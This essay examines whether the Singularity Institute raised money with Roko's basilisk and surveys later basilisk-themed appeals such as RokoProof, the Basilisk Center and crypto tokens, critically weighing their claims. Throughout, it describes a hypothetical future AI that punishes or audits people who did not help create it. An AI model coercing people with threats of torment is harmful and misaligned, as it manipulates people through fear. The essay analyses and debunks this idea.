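Written appeals are only part of how a charity raises money, and nobody outside the Institute's conversations with supporters knows what people said in them. In March 2010 the Institute invited supporters to get in touch about "targeted donations", and the July 2011 appeal gave a staff member's telephone number.

GiveWell (2011), which recommends charities to donors, published an interview in which the institute's staff discussed its finances and activities. They listed salaries of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky and $60,000 for Michael Vassar, the president, and said their fellowship programme cost about $15,000 a month. They called one activity "evangelism", meaning interesting more people in their work and preparing for a team that would build a Friendly AI. Talking to a charity evaluator is very different from talking to an anxious supporter, so the interview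 may not show how the staff appealed to supporters.

The Institute also had a reason to seek donations from ordinary forum readers as well as millionaires, though almost every charity has some such reason to want small donors. To keep its status as a public charity, it had to show that enough of its support came from the public, and large gifts counted towards this only up to a limit. At one point it told supporters that it was running short of public support and that small donations mattered.

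The lack of testimony is stronger evidence against private threats if a victim would have been likely to speak up. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that a member of staff privately used the threat on at least one donor. If such a story would have had an even chance of coming out by now, its absence should lower her estimate to about 5%. If that chance was 90%, she should lower it to about 1%.

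Such a donor might keep quiet out of embarrassment at having given money for fear of a machine that did not exist. Someone who still believed in the basilisk would have a better reason, because telling the story would expose other people to the danger. But donors who later stopped believing would no longer have that worry and might well be angry. They have also had sixteen years to speak, and a large audience unfriendly to the institute. Their silence is therefore strong evidence against a regular practice of threatening donors, but much weaker evidence against a single private remark.

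### Eight lives per dollar

The Institute did appeal to enormous stakes. One of its researchers, Anna Salamon, gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, described in its title as "a back of the envelope calculation" of how much it matters to know what matters. Critics have often quoted her estimate that a donation would save roughly eight lives per dollar.

A figure like that is easy to reach. Nearly 7 billion people were alive at the time, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million. If that cost $9 million, each dollar would save about eight people. Counting future generations would make the number vastly larger. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends almost entirely on whether $9 million given to this particular charity would cut the risk by one percentage point, and nobody knew how to measure that.

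In June 2010, about three weeks before Roko's post, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that people had asked several times for GiveWell's view of the Institute. He had read LessWrong and spoken to Vassar. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, though he said he was open to changing his mind.

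Karnofsky published a much longer criticism on LessWrong in May 2012. He argued that the Institute's case for its work was wrong and badly made and that its approach might even increase the danger from AI, and he saw little evidence that its staff were suited to the task. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of the Institute being right would justify a donation because so much was at stake. He did so for much the same reason that people refuse to pay Pascal's mugger, and he noted that prominent people at the Institute seemed to reject the argument too.

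Yudkowsky was one of them. He has said that he put the chance of a badly designed AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%, and that if it were under 1%, the Institute should drop AI and work on other risks. By his estimate, the danger was a realistic one, more like a serious illness than a stranger with magic powers.

This answers only part of the objection. A disaster may be quite likely even if a given $100 has only a minute chance of preventing it. In the calculation above, each dollar changes the odds by about one in a billion, whether the initial risk is 1% or 50%. A voter in a national election has similar odds of changing the result and may still have good reason to vote, so a small chance of making a difference does not by itself make an appeal a mugging. But donors facing such odds should want good evidence that the charity is competent, and Karnofsky complained that the Institute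 had not supplied it.

The same numbers show how far such an appeal is from the basilisk's personal threat. If a dollar reduces everybody's risk of dying by one in a billion, even a donor who values her own life at $10 million gets only about one cent's worth of safety for her dollar.

### What the ban implies

Yudkowsky's ban makes it hard to believe that the Institute wanted donors to hear the threat, unless the ban was meant as advertising. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suggested this possibility, citing a rule from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction that a strange plot sometimes makes sense if you assume the outcome was intended and ask who benefited. Others replied that successful schemes of this kind are rare outside novels, that LessWrong had no advertisements to profit from, and that the publicity was bad.

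The point about advertisements is weaker than it looks, because some LessWrong readers became donors, so the site could bring the Institute money without selling advertising. But the Institute's appeals of December 2010 and July 2011 did not use the publicity, and they mention neither the deleted post nor LessWrong.

The Institute's public ban on the argument does not rule out its having used the argument privately to raise money from people who had already read it. That would have been a strange way to raise money, however, since those readers had also seen Yudkowsky's reply, in which he told them to ignore acausal blackmail.

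The ban also makes the lack of testimony from the first five years less informative. If a frightened donor had written in 2011 about giving money to escape the basilisk, a moderator might have deleted the comment before many people saw it. The ban doesn't explain the lack of testimony after October 2015, when it ended and anyone who had donated out of fear could say so on LessWrong.

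## Projects that have asked for money in the basilisk's name

In 2015 Rob Bensinger complained, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, that nobody ever cited an example of someone using Roko's argument to get donations. Examples are now easy to find, though none comes from the Singularity Institute. Since 2018 a programmer, an artist and several obscure organisations have asked strangers for money in the basilisk's name. Most ask for cryptocurrency, which people can send without knowing anything about the recipient.

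### Protection charms and tokens of friendship

The programmer Michael Burge made the bluntest threat, as a joke. *Roko's Ransomware* (2018) told readers to send him 2 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, then worth more than $1,000, "and be spared from its wrath". He promised to spend the money on a large cluster of graphics processors that would bring the basilisk into existence. Donors would receive "Basilisk Protection Charms", which he urged them to buy for their friends and family before the price doubled.

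Burge told the reader that she might already be a simulation whom the AI was testing, and he drew up a table of what she stood to gain or lose:

| | Reader is real | Reader is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Donates | −2 ether | +∞ |
| Does not donate | 0 | −∞ |

As in Pascal's Wager, the infinite values in the table make donating look better, but it would look just as good at 2,000 ether. A donor cannot use the table to work out what protection is worth, so the person asking for the money chooses the price.

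Most of the post is a tutorial for Pyramid, a language Burge was developing for writing Ethereum contracts, which are programs that can receive money and pass it on. His contract forwarded every payment to him and recorded how much each person had sent. At the end of the post, he admitted that donations would fund Pyramid and that the charms would be "fun but worthless". He thought it much more likely that he would spend the money on anime pornography than that a donor would become a millionaire. Anyone who read to the end would have understood that the post was a joke, but the payment instructions appear near the top.

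The Basilisk Registry is at least partly an art project. Its creator, who uses the name shl0ms, offers two Ethereum tokens. One, *Friend of the Basilisk*, is for people who support rapid progress in AI. According to its listing on the digital marketplace OpenSea, the holder "hopes to be spared from the prospect of infinite torment". The holder of the other, *Foe of the Basilisk*, promises to resist advanced AI and accepts the risk of being tormented for it.

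The listings include instructions for future basilisks to treat Friends as allies, assume that Foes are still adversaries, and judge people by the tokens they "possess or have possessed". Under that rule, someone who bought both kinds of token would be both an ally and an adversary. People can generally send such tokens to any Ethereum address without the owner's permission, so someone could also make another person a Foe by buying a Foe token and sending it to them.

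Someone who believed the threat would never buy a Foe token, and she would seem to have no need for a Friend token either. The threat Roko described was meant to make people spend money on reducing existential risk. Buying a token only declares which side the buyer is on and does not help anyone build an AI.

### A foundation that doubted its own basilisk

The Basilisk Foundation was more earnest. It was on Twitter by February 2023, when it called the announcement of Google's chatbot Bard the start of an AI boom. It explained its plans in *The Basilisk Foundation*, an interview with the cryptocurrency newsletter Bit Education. The newsletter describes the Foundation as based in the United States and identifies the person who spoke for it only as "Chance".

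The Foundation had outlined a "possible" way of dividing donations. It would give 60% to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, 25% to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and 15% to "Google LaMDA". LaMDA was a language model, and it is not clear how anyone would donate to one or why Google would need the money. The three shares add up to 100%, so if the Foundation had followed this plan exactly, nothing would have been left for its own costs or for the people running it.

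The Foundation did not threaten anyone. It called the basilisk scenario "highly improbable", although it thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 35 years. When the interviewer asked how it positioned itself as a "safeguard or safety net", the Foundation talked about transparency and ethical guidelines and did not promise donors any protection. But it had named itself after the basilisk, and readers who knew the story could infer that a record of giving money to AI laboratories might spare them punishment.

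Of the projects that presented themselves as serious, this one came closest to doing what the AI in popular retellings wants, because the money would have gone to organisations that were building AI. A newsletter reader's $60 would have done very little to bring superintelligence closer, though, since Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January.

### The Basilisk Center

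The Basilisk Center presents itself as a small research institute. According to its *About the Center* page, a group of researchers and philosophers founded it in 2024. The center lists three people, including a former Oxford professor and a former director at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. Its *Community* page advertises fellowships, symposia and study groups in London, Berlin and New York.

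All of this is the Center's own account, and its scholarship is not very reliable. The Basilisk Center's *The Basilisk Hypothesis* says LessWrong banned the subject in 2012, but the ban came in 2010. Its reading list says Yudkowsky published "Timeless Decision Theory" on LessWrong in 2008, but the site did not exist yet.

The Basilisk Center asks for donations in Bitcoin or ether. Its *Support Our Work* says that contributions pay for researchers' stipends, teaching materials, study groups and a library. The Center calls small donors "Supporters" and large ones "Benefactors", but tells them that a gift's value lies in its intention, not its amount. In contrast, Roko's AI expected people to give everything they could spare.

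The Center says that it does not advocate the hypothesis as a true description of reality and takes no position on whether the calculations behind it are sound. But it does take a position on them when it tells readers that the expected cost of inaction is "potentially infinite" and that the rational response is to "understand, evaluate, and act". It says only that the AI might hold people "to account" if they knew about superintelligence and chose not to contribute. It never mentions torture, but readers who have been told that the cost may be infinite can probably guess that this is what it means.

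The explanation ends by inviting her to sign a pledge. Signatories of the Basilisk Center's *The Pledge of Contribution* acknowledge that they know about the hypothesis, commit to helping with the safe development of superintelligence, and agree to "bear witness to the truth of the Recursion". The Center explains that the first part means "acknowledging the truth of the hypothesis", which is hard to reconcile with not advocating it. It describes the pledge as a signal to a future intelligent system and as a dated record that people could cite as evidence of good faith "should the future require it".

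Signing the pledge is free. The Center says that financial support is "entirely separate" from it and that people can retract their signatures by email. It claims more than 1,200 signatories in 47 countries. Even if that number is right, it doesn't show how many of them donated, and a frightened person could sign, feel safer and not donate. But the Center emails signatories a confirmation, so it would have a way to ask them for money later.

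The Center also seems to expect some anxious visitors, since it offers a practice called the Vigil, which "transforms anxiety into intention". The practice takes about half an hour and consists of a reading, 15 minutes of silent reflection and choosing a personal commitment. Someone who already cannot stop thinking about the basilisk would probably be better off without the Vigil.

The Center calls the hypothesis an information hazard, an idea "so consequential" that merely being aware of it changes a person's moral obligations. It writes on its pledge page, "To know is to be implicated". Yet it explains the threat to everyone who visits the website, including people who have never heard of it. If the Center believed its own warning, it would be more considerate to take the website down. The whole site might be a deadpan art project or a hoax, but the Center does not say so anywhere in its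 appeal, and anyone can send money to the donation addresses it lists.

### RokoProof

RokoProof is the most elaborate of these projects and the only one to have announced a large sum. It describes itself as a public registry of people who support safe AI. Its press release, ACCESS Newswire's *Beyond the Infohazard* (2026), is dated 20 June and comes from Berlin. ACCESS Newswire distributes announcements that organisations write about themselves. The website of WBOC, a television station in Maryland, carried the release, so a casual reader might mistake it for local news.

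People who join RokoProof earn "Proof Units", which it describes as verifiable reputation points. They can earn them in three ways:

- They can donate to the project's treasury.
- They can write or share material about AI safety, which an automated filter scores before RokoProof publishes it on a "Wall of Proof".
- They can recruit other people, and receive a percentage of the units that those people earn.

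Donors get a better rate during the opening "Genesis Season", and units become harder to earn as the treasury grows. RokoProof does not give its rates in the release, but invented ones show how the system works. Suppose that donors receive 10 units per dollar until the treasury has taken in $100,000, and that the rate halves after each further $100,000. Suppose also that recruiters get 10%. A woman who gives $100 would then earn the following:

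| Treasury when she gives | Units per dollar | Her units | Her recruiter's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| $200,000 to $300,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 25 |

Once the treasury reached $300,000, the earliest donors would have given a third of the money and would hold 57% of the units that donors had earned. One of them could also have doubled her 1,000 units by persuading ten friends to donate $100 each at the opening rate.

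Multi-level marketing companies similarly reward people for joining early and recruiting others, but their members hope to make money. In a pyramid scheme, money from new recruits pays earlier members, whereas RokoProof describes no way of exchanging Proof Units for cash. The donations go to the treasury, and the units are worth something only if somebody eventually cares who has them.

RokoProof suggests that a future superintelligence might audit human history to see who supported safe development. If it does, RokoProof writes, "those who stayed silent will have left no record", and "Under decision theory, remaining silent is still a choice". RokoProof does not say what would happen to them, but earlier in the release it explains that the AI in Roko's argument might reward people who helped create it while "ignoring or punishing" those who did not. RokoProof says that it wants to move the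 conversation away from fear, but the many reasons to hurry in its release depend largely on that fear.

The appeal is odd even on its own terms, because an AI able to audit all of human history could check bank records and would not need a special list. If it had wanted help, it would also have no use for a list of who gave it. RokoProof says it will spend the treasury on alignment research and tools, on reaching more people, and on the registry that records the donations, but does not say how much will go to each.

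RokoProof also made the clearest effort to reach bystanders. It sent its appeal to news sites, explained the basilisk to readers who had never heard of it, and gave its supporters a reason to bring in their friends. Burge was writing for programmers, and visitors to the Basilisk Center's website have to find it themselves.

The release lists its media contact as "Roko". This does not show any link to the man who wrote the 2010 post, since anyone could choose that name for a project about Roko's basilisk. The release refers to him in the third person, as "a user named Roko". Its other spokesman is a "digital archivist" called "The Keeper", so RokoProof does not seem to give people's real names.

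### Coins named after the basilisk

Several cryptocurrencies also use the basilisk's name. People buy them mainly from other traders, usually hoping the price will rise, so a purchase is not a donation and may not be motivated by fear.

The largest of these projects is ROKO, a coin that CoinMarketCap's *Roko price* describes as an attempt to grapple with the implications of an AI that would build a virtual reality "to discipline those who did not contribute to its development". In August 2026 the coin had about 3,780 holders and a market value of $1.11 million, and its price had fallen about 97% from its March 2024 peak. Market value is the price of one coin multiplied by the number in circulation, so it does not measure how much the project raised.

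ROKO's promoters seem to have stopped using the basilisk. In June 2026, CoinGecko's *Roko Network* described the project as a provider of extremely precise clocks for blockchains and robots, and did not mention the basilisk. The project has a treasury, and its coin holders vote on how to spend it. In *Month-to-Month Retainer for Principal Architect Joseph Magly*, Magly asked them for $12,500 a month ($150,000 a year) from December 2025 to finish a timing system, and they agreed.

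Bitquery's *ROKO (Roko's Basilisk) Token on Solana* lists a coin at the other end of the market. The coin runs on a different network and had not been traded in the previous 24 hours. Anyone can create such a coin in a few minutes, and the name shows only that its creator had heard of the basilisk.

### What outsiders can check

RokoProof says that its treasury holds "over 353 045 USD in settled funds". If that is true, it has collected nearly half as much as the Singularity Institute received in contributions in 2010. RokoProof is the only source for the figure. The release does not explain what "settled" means, say how many people gave, or provide an account that anyone could inspect. It says the project has issued "many" Proof Units but does not give a number. No independent report on RokoProof has been found, only copies of the release.

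The total might also include money from the project's founders. Founders often put their own savings into a new charity or company, and a balance that already looks large makes outsiders more willing to give. So even an audited balance of $353,045 would not show that outsiders had given that much.

The Basilisk Center promises "transparent stewardship", but says that its financial reports are available to contributors on request, so people apparently cannot see them before deciding whether to give. The Center also says that an independent board reviews its budget every year, but does not name the board's members on its donation page.

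In principle, cryptocurrency makes some of these projects easier to check than an ordinary charity. Bitcoin and Ethereum record every payment on public ledgers, so anyone can look up what has arrived at the Center's published addresses or passed through Burge's contract. The ledgers do not show who sent the money or why, so a project's owner could send money to his own address from another account and it would look the same as a gift from a stranger.

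The Basilisk Registry's marketplace listing does not establish how much money the project raised. OpenSea listed 202 Foe tokens, with one for sale at 0.019 ether. If all 202 had sold at that price, buyers would have spent about 3.8 ether. But 0.019 ether was only an asking price, and most of the money from a resale goes to the previous owner. The artist may have earned more than 3.8 ether when he first issued the tokens, or he may have earned nothing. Foe tokens were also for people willing to defy the basilisk, so they are a poor measure of how many people paid because they were afraid of it.

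The Basilisk Foundation gave no total in its interview, and neither OpenAI nor the Allen Institute is known to have received anything from it. No one has said publicly that they gave to any of these projects out of fear of punishment. Burge's readers may have been paying for a joke or a programming language, and the Registry's buyers for art.
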